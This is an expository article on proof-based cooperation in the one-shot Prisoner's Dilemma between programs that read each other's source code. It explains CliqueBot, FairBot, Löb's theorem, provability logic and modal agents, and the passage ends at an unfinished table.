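# Proof-based cooperation between programs that use different code and different formal theories

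## Programs that read each other's code, and the logic they use

In proof-based cooperation, two computer programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Before acting, each program reads the other's source code and searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The idea draws on game theory, which studies what players gain from different strategies, and on mathematical logic, which studies what systems of axioms can prove, including about themselves. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves go back to 1984. Proofs might make cooperation less fragile by extending it to programs written in different languages or even based on different axioms. There is a fairly precise answer to how much difference the method tolerates, but deriving it requires some game theory and more logic.

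### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), neither knowing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with Player 1's first in each pair:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

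Switching from C to D raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. So both defect and get 1 each, though both would get 2 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Other authors use different numbers, but only the order matters: defecting alone gives a player the most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. The game has no second round in which to punish a defector, and the players have no reputation to protect.

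In a program game, each player submits a computer program, each program receives the other's source code, and the programs then output C or D. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions for a machine and a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read. If the players submit programs p and q, their moves are p(q), the output of p when it reads q, and q(p), the output of q when it reads p. Their payoffs are those for that pair of moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

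All this assumes that the programs give an answer. Tennenholtz ensured this by using a small programming language without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows programs that never halt and assigns them a default move, such as D.

The two simplest programs ignore the other program's code. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D. A pair of CooperateBots is not a program equilibrium, because either player could earn 3 by submitting DefectBot instead. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, because no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium outcome even when programs can read each other's code. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a pair of moves is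 a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the two programs that always play those moves form a program equilibrium.

Letting programs read each other's code makes additional equilibria possible. A player who switches programs may also change what the opponent does, because the opponent reads the new program. CliqueBot and FairBot both rely on this. CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of its own source code, while FairBot cooperates if and only if a given theory proves that the opponent cooperates with it.

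### How a program can refer to itself

Both of those programs have to refer to their own source code. FairBot, for instance, needs a proof about what the opponent does when given FairBot's code, so it needs access to that code. The easy solution is to give each program its own source code as an extra input, and Oesterheld mostly assumes this. A programmer can also do without the extra input by writing a quine, a program that reproduces its own source.

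The trick works in English too. Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself: *Write out the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* The unquoted words are the command, and the quoted copy is the text it acts on. A program built the same way can assemble a complete copy of its source in memory and then use the copy however its author likes, such as by comparing it with the opponent's file or placing it inside a statement to prove. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about computable functions, guarantees that for any computation on a program's source, some program carries out that computation on its own source.

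### Theories, numbers and programs

A theory is a set of axioms that a computer can list, together with the usual rules of logical deduction. A proof in the theory is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. The notation T ⊢ X means "theory T proves X".

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the whole numbers. It has a handful of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus a scheme of induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The scheme yields one axiom for each property that the language of arithmetic can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

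Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is a theory about sets that is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. Numbers are not among its basic notions, but they can be defined as particular sets. Logicians say that ZFC interprets PA, because under this translation it proves everything that PA proves. It also proves much more about numbers. Two programs that reason in different theories can therefore both prove sentences about numbers, even if their theories share no vocabulary.

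PA's statements are only about numbers, so a program must be encoded as a number before PA can prove anything about it. Kurt Gödel showed how to do this for formulas and proofs in 1931. Each symbol gets a number, and each sequence of numbers is then combined into a single number, for example by using them as the exponents of successive primes. The sequence 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factoring 600 recovers the sequence. Many other codings would work, provided that a computer can translate in both directions. The code of a formula X is written ⌜X⌝.

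Two arithmetical formulas matter most for program games. The first, which Duclaux and colleagues write Run(x, y, z), expresses that the program with code x, run on input y, halts with output z. It turns "the opponent cooperates with this program" into a sentence about three particular numbers. The second expresses that the number p codes a proof, in theory T, of the sentence X with code x. Putting "there is a number p such that" in front gives the sentence □_T X, which states that T proves X.

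T ⊢ X and □_T X are easy to confuse. T ⊢ X is a claim about T made from outside T, while □_T X is a sentence of arithmetic that PA, ZFC or T itself may or may not prove. □_T X is true exactly when T ⊢ X. But theories can fail to prove true sentences, and unsound theories prove false ones, so what a theory proves about provability can differ from what is actually provable.

Self-reference has a counterpart in arithmetic, called the diagonal lemma. Take any formula F(x) with one open place. Then there is a sentence ψ such that

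T ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) and returns the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), the sentence formed by substituting the formula's own code for x. This function is computable, so arithmetic can express it. Now let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). By definition, ψ amounts to F(e(⌜β⌝)), and e(⌜β⌝) is the code of β(⌜β⌝), which is ψ. People often gloss ψ as "I have property F", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* advises caution with that gloss. The lemma shows that ψ and F(⌜ψ⌝) are provably equivalent, which is all the proofs below need, but not that they have the same meaning.

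### Why PA proves every true halting statement

Suppose that program p, reading program q, halts after 4,000 steps with output C. Fixed rules determine how each step changes the machine's memory, so one can write down the whole run, state by state, as a finite text and code that text as a single number h. To verify that h records such a run, one checks that the first state is the right starting state, that each later state follows from the one before by the rules, and that the last state shows the output C. Once everything is coded as numbers, these checks are calculations like 7 × 8 = 56, only longer, and PA proves every correct calculation of this kind. So PA proves that h records a run of p on q ending in C. It follows in one step that some number records such a run, which is the sentence Run(p, q, C).

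Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without the induction scheme, proves all true statements of this form, so the argument does not depend on induction. PA also proves that a program's output is unique, so if a program halts and defects, PA proves that it does not cooperate.

When a program runs forever, no finite record shows that it will never stop. PA can often prove by induction that it won't stop, as with an obvious loop. But no sound theory proves every true statement of the form "this program never halts".

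Provability is on the favourable side of this divide, because a program that lists the proofs of T and halts when it reaches a proof of X will halt exactly if T proves X. Hence if T proves X, then PA proves □_T X, even if T is much stronger than PA. For example, when ZFC proves a theorem that PA cannot prove, PA still proves that ZFC proves it, because this only requires checking the finished proof.

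### Consistent theories and sound ones

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then the sentence ¬□_T ⊥, abbreviated Con(T), states that T is consistent. A theory is sound if everything it proves about numbers and programs is true. A sound theory is consistent, since contradictions are false, but a consistent theory need not be sound. The standard counterexample depends on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that if T is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then T does not prove Con(T). The theorem rules out only a proof inside T. For example, ZFC proves Con(PA), but if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Con(ZFC).

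PA is consistent, and adding the axiom ¬Con(PA), "PA is inconsistent", gives another consistent theory. If the new theory were inconsistent, PA alone would refute the added axiom by proving Con(PA), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the new theory proves a false statement, that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1.

PA + ¬Con(PA) also proves false statements about programs. A program that searches the proofs of PA and halts at the first contradiction will run forever, but PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it halts. For each particular number, the theory also proves that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA. The theory is still consistent, because a proof is finite and cannot combine infinitely many separate cases. Consistency therefore does not guarantee that a program does what a theory proves it does. A theory is 1-consistent if it proves no false sentence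 of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property", which covers halting statements. This condition is stronger than consistency but weaker than requiring every theorem to be true, and PA + ¬Con(PA) does not meet it.

Adding the opposite axiom, Con(PA), to PA gives the theory PA+1. In general, PA+(n+1) is PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues count PA itself as PA+0 in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. If PA is sound, each new axiom is true, so every theory in the series is also sound, and each proves something its predecessor does not. ZFC proves all of these axioms.

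DefectBot shows what the extra axiom adds. PA proves that DefectBot does not cooperate, but it does not prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that PA leaves even one sentence unproved would prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. PA+1 can. By the argument about checking finished proofs, PA proves that it proves that DefectBot does not cooperate. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would prove a contradiction, which the extra axiom of PA+1 rules out. PA can therefore confirm that a search through its own proofs succeeds, but it can never confirm that an unlimited search fails.

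### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability is itself provable. Gödel had already shown that a consistent theory cannot prove a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability. Henkin's sentence, however, could seemingly be either provable and therefore true, or unprovable and therefore false. Martin Löb settled the question in 1955, and in doing so isolated three facts about □ that are now known as the derivability conditions. Because only one theory T is involved here, we can write □ instead of □_T.

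- If T ⊢ X, then T ⊢ □X. Whatever T proves, T proves that it proves. A proof, once found, is a finite object that T can check.
- T ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). T proves that its provable sentences are closed under the basic step of deduction. Given a proof of "if X then Y" and a proof of X, one joins them and adds the line Y.
- T ⊢ □X → □□X. This is the first condition again, carried out within T: T proves that if it proves X, then it proves that it proves X.

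PA and ZFC both meet these conditions. Löb's theorem then reads:

*If T ⊢ □X → X, then T ⊢ X.*

In words, if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X. The proof below follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, with a few intermediate steps written out. It uses the diagonal lemma to get a sentence B equivalent to "if T proves B, then X".

1. T ⊢ □X → X. This is the assumption.
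2. T ⊢ B ↔ (□B → X). The diagonal lemma supplies B.
3. T ⊢ □(B → (□B → X)). Take the left-to-right half of line 2 and apply the first condition.
4. T ⊢ □B → □(□B → X). Apply the second condition to line 3.
5. T ⊢ □(□B → X) → (□□B → □X). This is the second condition once more.
6. T ⊢ □B → □□B. This is the third condition.
7. T ⊢ □B → □X. Given □B, line 4 yields □(□B → X) and line 6 yields □□B; line 5 turns the two into □X.
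8. T ⊢ □B → X. Combine line 7 with the assumption in line 1.
9. T ⊢ B. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 2, so B follows.
10. T ⊢ □B. Apply the first condition to line 9.
11. T ⊢ X. Lines 8 and 10 give X.

The assumption does its work in line 8 and nowhere else. Up to line 7 the argument holds for any sentence X at all.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. If T proves that a sentence X is equivalent to □X, then T ⊢ □X → X, and so T ⊢ X. The second incompleteness theorem also follows. Con(T) is the sentence ¬□⊥, which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proved Con(T), Löb's theorem would give T ⊢ ⊥, and T would be inconsistent.

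By the theorem, a theory T proves "if T proves X, then X" only for those sentences X that it proves anyway. Many people find this backwards at first, because the statement seems so modest that a reasonable theory should be able to prove it for every X, including those it cannot settle. For most sentences, then, the assumption in line 1 is a demanding one. Sentences about programs that act on proofs are an exception, because a program's code can make the step from "there is a proof" to "it happens" true by construction. If someone writes a program to cooperate whenever it finds a certain proof, any theory with enough arithmetic can verify that step from the source code.

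None of the eleven lines assumes that T is sound, or even that it is consistent. Löb's theorem holds for PA + ¬Con(PA) just as it does for PA. If the theorem can make two programs cooperate, it can do so through a theory that proves falsehoods. Whether the programs cooperate is therefore a separate question from whether it is safe to rely on such proofs.

The proof also uses only one theory. Every box refers to T, and the steps depend on that. Suppose two strangers each write a program for the game, and one program searches for proofs in PA while the other searches in ZFC. There are now two different boxes, □_PA and □_ZFC, and a statement provable in ZFC may not be provable in PA. Each program reads the other's code and looks for a proof, in its own theory, that the other will cooperate. Do they cooperate?

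## Cooperation with exact copies, 1984 to 2009

The first programs to cooperate in this game compared their own source code with their opponent's. They did not search for proofs, so the choice between formal theories such as PA and ZFC did not affect them. R. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984 in an unpublished paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, and three other authors presented it again over the next twenty years.

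Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, started from Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in identical positions will reason identically and so make the same choice. On this argument, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each player should cooperate because both prefer the first. Howard replaced the people with programs to avoid a hard question about free will and causation, which is whether one person's choice can settle another's. He borrowed K. G. Binmore's suggestion of studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. Such players can see how an opponent makes its decisions, but they cannot tell which individual it is.

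If each program chooses its move by simulating the other, every simulation contains another simulation and neither program finishes. Howard's program, MIRROR, avoids this by only checking whether the opponent's text is the same as its own. To show that a program can do this, he printed one in BASIC with 37 lines: eighteen instructions, the same eighteen again as data, and a final END. It checks that the first half of the opponent's listing matches its stored lines as instructions and that the second half matches the same lines as data. This is the quotation trick from the English example, applied to code. Just before the paper went to print, Howard discovered that McAfee had established the result independently.

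Oesterheld also credits the program to a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein on bounded rationality. Tennenholtz's interest in it in 2004 came from Internet commerce, where software agents such as eBay's bidding proxies already acted for people. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each wants to use the other's space but would rather keep their own private. The name CliqueBot dates from 2014, when Barasz and colleagues called a program's identical copies its clique.

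### Why two copies form an equilibrium

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's source code = own source code:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs return C, and each player gets 2. If Player 2 submits a different program q instead, the texts differ, so Player 1's program returns D. Player 2 then gets 0 if q cooperates and 1 if q defects. Player 2 therefore does worse by switching, and by symmetry so does Player 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

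The proof is short because it doesn't analyze how q works, but for the same reason, Player 2 loses even if q differs from CliqueBot by a single blank space.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, Barasz and colleagues' term for a program that never cooperates while its opponent defects. CliqueBot cooperates only with a program that has the same text. If the computer runs both programs the same way, the other program makes the same comparison and cooperates too.

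Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays the other nine once. A defector gets 1 point in every game, for a total of 9. A copy of MIRROR gets 2 points in each of its four games against other copies and 1 point in each of its five games against defectors, for a total of 13.

Howard answered the objection that two copies of one program are a single player, which would leave no dilemma. He replied that a program could compare only the subroutine that its opponent uses for this game, which would leave the two programs free to differ everywhere else. He also pointed out that two different programs, P and Q, can be written so that each cooperates with the other but not with its own copies. The method therefore does not strictly require the two players to be alike, only that each program find the exact text it expects.

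### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

A folk theorem describes the payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. The classical versions concern repeated games, where the punishment comes in later rounds. Tennenholtz proved one for games played once, with any number of players. Each player has a threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, however well the player responds. Programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, with or without randomising, provided everyone gets at least their threat point.

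In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player's threat point is 1, because a player whose opponent defects can still get 1 by defecting. If Player 1 cooperates with probability p and Player 2 with probability q, their expected payoffs are 1 − p + 2q and 1 − q + 2p. If Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 cooperates with probability 3/4, Player 1 expects 1.5 and Player 2 expects 2.25. Two programs can sustain this unequal split because both players get more than 1.

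In Tennenholtz's construction, all players submit the same file. It lists an agreed strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, the strategies the others will use to punish that player. Each program compares the other players' files with its own. If they all match, it plays its part of the agreement, and if one differs, it plays its part of the punishment. Checking whether the files are identical is enough because the punishment works whatever the deviator does, so the others need to know only who deviated.

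### The case for comparing files

Few methods are better than this one when the players can agree on a file in advance. It takes a single pass through the text, whereas a search for proofs can take astronomically long. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) looked for a more flexible method in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, but they grant that comparing text is computationally simple and easy to implement. The programmer doesn't need to use logic or trust any axioms. An unsound theory such as PA + ¬Con(PA) cannot mislead CliqueBot, because CliqueBot uses no theory.

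The method also works for a wide range of games. Oesterheld noted in 2022 that none of the more flexible approaches he discusses is enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players. If a trade association published one file and all its members submitted it, they would not need proofs to cooperate.

### Two populations one character apart

Howard himself noted that inserting extra spaces in one line of his BASIC program and changing the matching data line produces a second program that recognises itself but defects against the first. Critch illustrates the same weakness with an added comment and with two programs written in C++ and Python.

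The problem remains even when, as in the work of Barasz and colleagues, the players are formulas of arithmetic and a player's source code is its Gödel number. Coding by powers of primes turns the sequence 3, 1, 2 into 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. If the exponents go in the opposite order, it becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1500. So if two people write CliqueBot with different numberings, their programs will defect against each other.

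Suppose ten players each play the other nine once. Five submit a version of CliqueBot called A, and five submit B, which is the same except for one extra space at the end of a line. Each A gets 2 points from each of its four copies and 1 from each B, for a total of 13, the same as MIRROR scored against five defectors. A does no better against B than against DefectBot, although the people who wrote A and B wanted the same thing and wrote almost the same file.

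If n players split into groups of m identical programs, each player scores 2(m − 1) + (n − m) = n + m − 2.

| Ten programs submitted | Points per player |
|---|---|
| Ten copies of A | 18 |
| Five copies of A, five of B | 13 |
| Ten versions of CliqueBot, all different | 9 |
| Ten DefectBots | 9 |

With only two players, one submitting A and the other B, both get 1. Either could get 2 by switching to the other's file, so the pair is not an equilibrium. But if both switch, the files still differ and the programs still defect. To cooperate, the players would have to agree on a version beforehand, which the game does not allow.

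In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem "very brittle". CliqueBot fails to cooperate with any of the four more flexible programs that Oesterheld compares.

### Lists of accepted programs

No program can determine in every case whether another program behaves the same way it does, so a test for identical behaviour cannot fully replace a test for identical text. Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* derives this from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program computes a given function.

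Barasz and colleagues consider a more modest fix, a program that contains a list of source codes and cooperates with any opponent on it. Before adding B to A's list, A's author has to work out whether B will cooperate when it reads A, and nothing in A helps with this. If the author gets it wrong, A cooperates with a defector and gets 0. CliqueBot avoids this risk because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which are bound to cooperate back.

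In one of Howard's examples, the programmer does the reasoning about whether to cooperate. Suppose a program on a fast computer can always work out what a program on a slow computer will do, and then makes the same move. A programmer who knows this should have the slow program cooperate with the fast one, and so stores the fast program's listing in it and adds an instruction to cooperate if the opponent matches that listing. The slow program does not contain the reason for cooperating, so it defects against an equally good fast program with a different listing.

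Lists also require a lot of coordination. A and B cannot each contain the other's complete text, because each file would have to be longer than the other. Programmers can get around this with the recursion theorem, as with Howard's P and Q, but then they have to design the two programs together. Adding a name to A's list also changes A's own text, so programs that accepted the old A will defect against the new one until their programmers update them.

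Nakayama replaces the list with a rule that counts programs as kin if they descend from a common ancestor, for example by the addition of redundant instructions. With a suitable definition of kinship, a computer can always decide whether two programs are kin, and a family can have infinitely many members. Programs can therefore still cooperate after many harmless edits, but programs from different families still defect against each other.

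Nakayama also proves that for every program that cooperates exactly with its kin, some program outside the family makes all the same moves. The outsider therefore cooperates with every member of the family, but every member defects against it. For example, if a faithful translation of CliqueBot from Python into C++ kept the original's rule of cooperating only with the Python text, it would cooperate with the original, which would defect, and receive a payoff of 0.

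### Arbitrary programs and contracts

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) dropped Tennenholtz's ban on loops and let players submit any program. To discourage endless computation, Fortnow multiplied a player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the program takes and δ is slightly less than 1, such as 1 − 10⁻¹². A player whose program never halts gets a payoff of zero. Fortnow's folk theorem also covers correlated play, in which the players' random choices depend on each other. Each program carries a random string, and the two programs combine their strings to select a pair of moves.

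Apart from that string, Fortnow's programs still check whether the opponent's text is the expected one. If it isn't, they simulate the opponent and make the move that gives it the lowest payoff. Suppose the agreement is mutual cooperation and Player 2 adds a comment to their own program. Player 2's program still finds the expected text in Player 1's file, so it cooperates. Player 1's program finds an unexpected text, simulates Player 2's program, determines that it will cooperate, and defects. Ignoring the tiny discount for running time, the comment reduces Player 2's payoff from 2 to 0, whereas two mismatched CliqueBots would get 1 each.

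Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, studied contracts and laws that refer to one another. Pennsylvania, for example, exempts some out-of-state residents from its income tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement. A reciprocal law is one that exempts people from states with reciprocal laws, so the definition refers to itself. Peters and Szentes wrote contracts as arithmetic formulas that take the Gödel codes of the other contracts as input, and handled the self-reference with the construction used to prove the diagonal lemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting contract cooperates if the other contract's code equals its own and defects otherwise.

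They also proved a folk theorem. It shows that no equilibrium of their game gives a player less than the threat point, which they define for moves without randomisation. Tennenholtz's proof leaves this open. The theorem assumes that the players have no private information. The published version, *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012), shows that when players do have private information, contracts can generally support fewer outcomes than a central planner could.

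Peters and Szentes recognised that a contract that compares codes will defect against an equivalent contract written differently. Their language also allows a contract to make cooperation depend on whether the two contracts describe the same function, since arithmetic can express that condition. But no program can check the condition in every case. The contracts they use to prove the folk theorem are computable and still compare codes.

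To cooperate, a player needs to know only what the opponent does when it reads that player's program, so the two programs need not have the same text or compute the same function. If that single run ends in cooperation, PA can prove that it does.

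## Proofs in place of copies, 2013 and 2014

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, instead of comparing their source code. For now, we assume that every program uses the same theory, Peano arithmetic (PA), so two programs can differ only in their code.

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent cooperates when it reads FairBot:
        return C
    else:
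        return D
```

The idea began as a puzzle in *AI cooperation in practice*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong by Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it). He turned Henkin's question into a program that looks for a proof that it will itself output 1. The program outputs 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if a huge but finite search fails. In a harder version, two programs, which may have entirely different origins and designs, each look for a proof that both will give the same output. Slepnev thought that they would cooperate, but warned that he had studied the subject for only four days. Barasz and colleagues developed the general theory at a workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. They credit Slepnev with the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, from an unpublished draft that LaVictoire and colleagues date to 2012.

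If FairBot is written as a program that looks through all possible proofs, and PA has no proof that the opponent cooperates, the program never finishes, so it never returns D. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating the players as formulas of arithmetic, which are true or false whether or not any computation ends. LaVictoire and colleagues instead give the programs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers at once whether PA proves a given sentence. A runnable program would have to limit the length of the proofs it checks.

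### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose two identical copies of FairBot play each other, and let F be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of F, so PA proves □F → F from the source code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves F, so both copies cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues give a second proof for two separately written programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". FairBot₁ looks for a proof of B, and FairBot₂ looks for a proof of A.

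1. PA ⊢ □B → A. This follows from the code of FairBot₁.
2. PA ⊢ □A → B. This follows from the code of FairBot₂.
3. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). Combine lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extend it by a step to a proof of A, or to a proof of B.
5. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). Combine lines 4 and 3.
6. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. Apply Löb's theorem to the sentence A ∧ B.

Since PA proves B, FairBot₁ cooperates, and since PA proves A, so does FairBot₂.

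The first step of the short proof relies on the programs being identical. Löb's theorem requires the same sentence inside and outside the box, but line 1 has B inside and A outside. If the programs were identical, A and B would be the same sentence, so line 1 would already have the required form. The longer proof gets that form in line 5 by treating the two moves as a single sentence, without ever substituting one move for the other.

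### Why neither program has to go first

Most people expect the two programs to defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, including himself, all got the answer wrong at first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". They asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and after five minutes of discussion around 95% predicted defection. The usual reasoning is that each program is waiting for the other to cooperate, and nothing in either one's code lets it cooperate without proof that the other will.

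FairBot searches through a list of possible proofs for a proof of B, without running its opponent or waiting for it. Whether the list contains such a proof does not depend on anything the programs do while they run. The proof also doesn't need to contain an endless chain of proofs about proofs, because Löb's theorem uses a single finite sentence instead. That sentence comes from the diagonal lemma, and Critch and colleagues paraphrase it as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate".

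Whether the programs cooperate or defect depends on which proof they look for, even though mutual defection looks just as self-consistent as mutual cooperation. Critch and colleagues also studied a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Although it sounds friendlier than FairBot, two copies of it defect against each other if they search far enough, again by a version of Löb's theorem.

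James Payor suggested a different test that makes the players' reasoning easier to follow. A player *betrays* another if it defects even though PA proves that the other cooperates. Payor's program cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will not betray it. In symbols, two such programs satisfy A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □(□B → A).

Suppose PA proves A. Then it also proves the weaker statement □B → A. The second program is searching for a proof of that statement, so it cooperates. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □A → B, which says that the second program cooperates if PA proves that the first does. This is the statement the first program is trying to prove, so it cooperates, and by the same argument so does the second. The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, which is needed only to show that every FairBot also fits Payor's description.

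### What PA has to verify about each program

PA has to prove only lines 1 and 2 about the programs. Line 1 covers any proof of B that might exist, so checking one finished run is not enough to prove it. For a program that actually searches, PA proves by induction that the search reaches every candidate proof, in whatever order, unless it stops earlier, and that it stops only to return C.

The order of the proofs can matter if a program has another way to stop. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, describes programs that search for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect at the same time, and run forever if they find neither. Suppose such a program returns D as soon as it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Line 1 then no longer follows directly from the code in PA, because PA cannot rule out that both proofs exist and that the proof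 of defection comes first. Ruling that out would amount to proving that PA is consistent. The post's own "fair" program does cooperate with itself, but its condition for defecting is more complicated and compares the positions of two proofs in the list.

Lines 1 and 2 also use only half of FairBot's definition. They require each program to cooperate *if* there is a proof, but not *only if* there is one. The "only if" half protects FairBot from cooperating with a program that defects. For example, a program could follow FairBot's rule but also cooperate with any opponent whose file has an even number of characters. It would still satisfy its line of the proof, so it and FairBot would cooperate. But it would also cooperate with a DefectBot whose file has an even number of characters, and get 0.

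Changes to comments and spacing don't affect the argument. If someone adds a comment to FairBot₂, sentences A and B will mention the new file, but that file still searches for the same kind of proof, so both lines still hold.

The proof needs one more step when the programs are written in different languages. Suppose FairBot₁ is written in Python and FairBot₂ in C++. To state B, FairBot₁ needs an arithmetical description of how C++ programs run, and that description may differ from the one FairBot₂'s programmer would use. Call the two versions of the sentence B and B′. The proof still works if PA proves B ↔ B′, because PA then also proves □B ↔ □B′, by the first two derivability conditions. For ordinary descriptions of the same language, PA can prove B ↔ B′ by induction on the number of steps in a run.

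Critch and colleagues stress that their results hold for programs in any language, whereas Tennenholtz invented a language for his. Earlier reviewers of the paper by Critch and colleagues had thought that such results required a special language. Critch and colleagues write that whether the generalisation is obvious seems to depend on the reader.

The same holds if two programmers number formulas differently, giving each FairBot its own formula for "PA proves X". A simple calculation converts one numbering into the other, and PA proves that this conversion turns each proof into a proof of the same sentence. The two formulas are therefore interchangeable. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard wrote his version of CliqueBot in BASIC while McAfee used the language of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other. Two FairBots written in those languages would still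 cooperate.

### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues extended the argument from FairBot to a whole class of programs, which they call modal agents. A program X is a modal agent if, for every opponent Z, PA proves a statement of this form:

X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(Z cooperates with X, Z cooperates with Y₁, …, Z cooperates with Yₙ).

The formula φ combines these sentences using "and", "or", "not" and □, and every mention of a move must be inside a □. So X can respond to what PA proves about Z's moves, but not to the moves themselves. The programs Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents, and each modal agent has a rank, which prevents these definitions from being circular.

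For FairBot, φ is □(Z cooperates with X). CooperateBot and DefectBot are modal agents whose formulas are always true and always false, respectively. PrudentBot is a more cautious relative of FairBot, and its formula also depends on what its opponent does against DefectBot. The formula ¬□⊥ also fits the definition, though it doesn't mention the opponent. It defines a program, here called ConsistencyBot, that cooperates unless PA proves a contradiction.

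Theorem 4.7 of the 2014 paper states that the moves two modal agents make against each other depend only on their modal formulas. For example, the formulas of two FairBots give A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Substituting the second into the first gives A ↔ □□A, an equation with one unknown sentence. Provability logic, the study of the laws that □ obeys, guarantees that such an equation has a solution if the unknown occurs only inside boxes, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent in PA. The agents' code does not appear in the equation, so it cannot affect the solution.

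Any provable sentence ⊤, such as 0 = 0, is a solution, because PA proves both ⊤ and □□⊤. So A is provably equivalent to ⊤, which means PA proves that FairBot₁ cooperates. For mutual defection to be a solution, PA would have to prove ⊥ ↔ □□⊥, and hence ¬□□⊥. This sentence is true if PA is sound, but PA cannot prove it, because it implies Con(PA).

Without the boxes, the equations would be A ↔ B and B ↔ A, which allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge had tried a similar approach, in which strategies depend directly on each other's moves. Barasz and colleagues object that this approach often produces several solutions or none.

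The theorem also gives a way to calculate the moves without searching for proofs, and two members of the group wrote software to do it. The method assigns each sentence a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At any level, □X is true if X is true at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every sentence that begins with □ is true there, as if PA proved everything. Each program's move eventually stops changing as the levels rise, and if PA and its extensions PA+n are sound, this final move is the one the program actually makes.

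| Players | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
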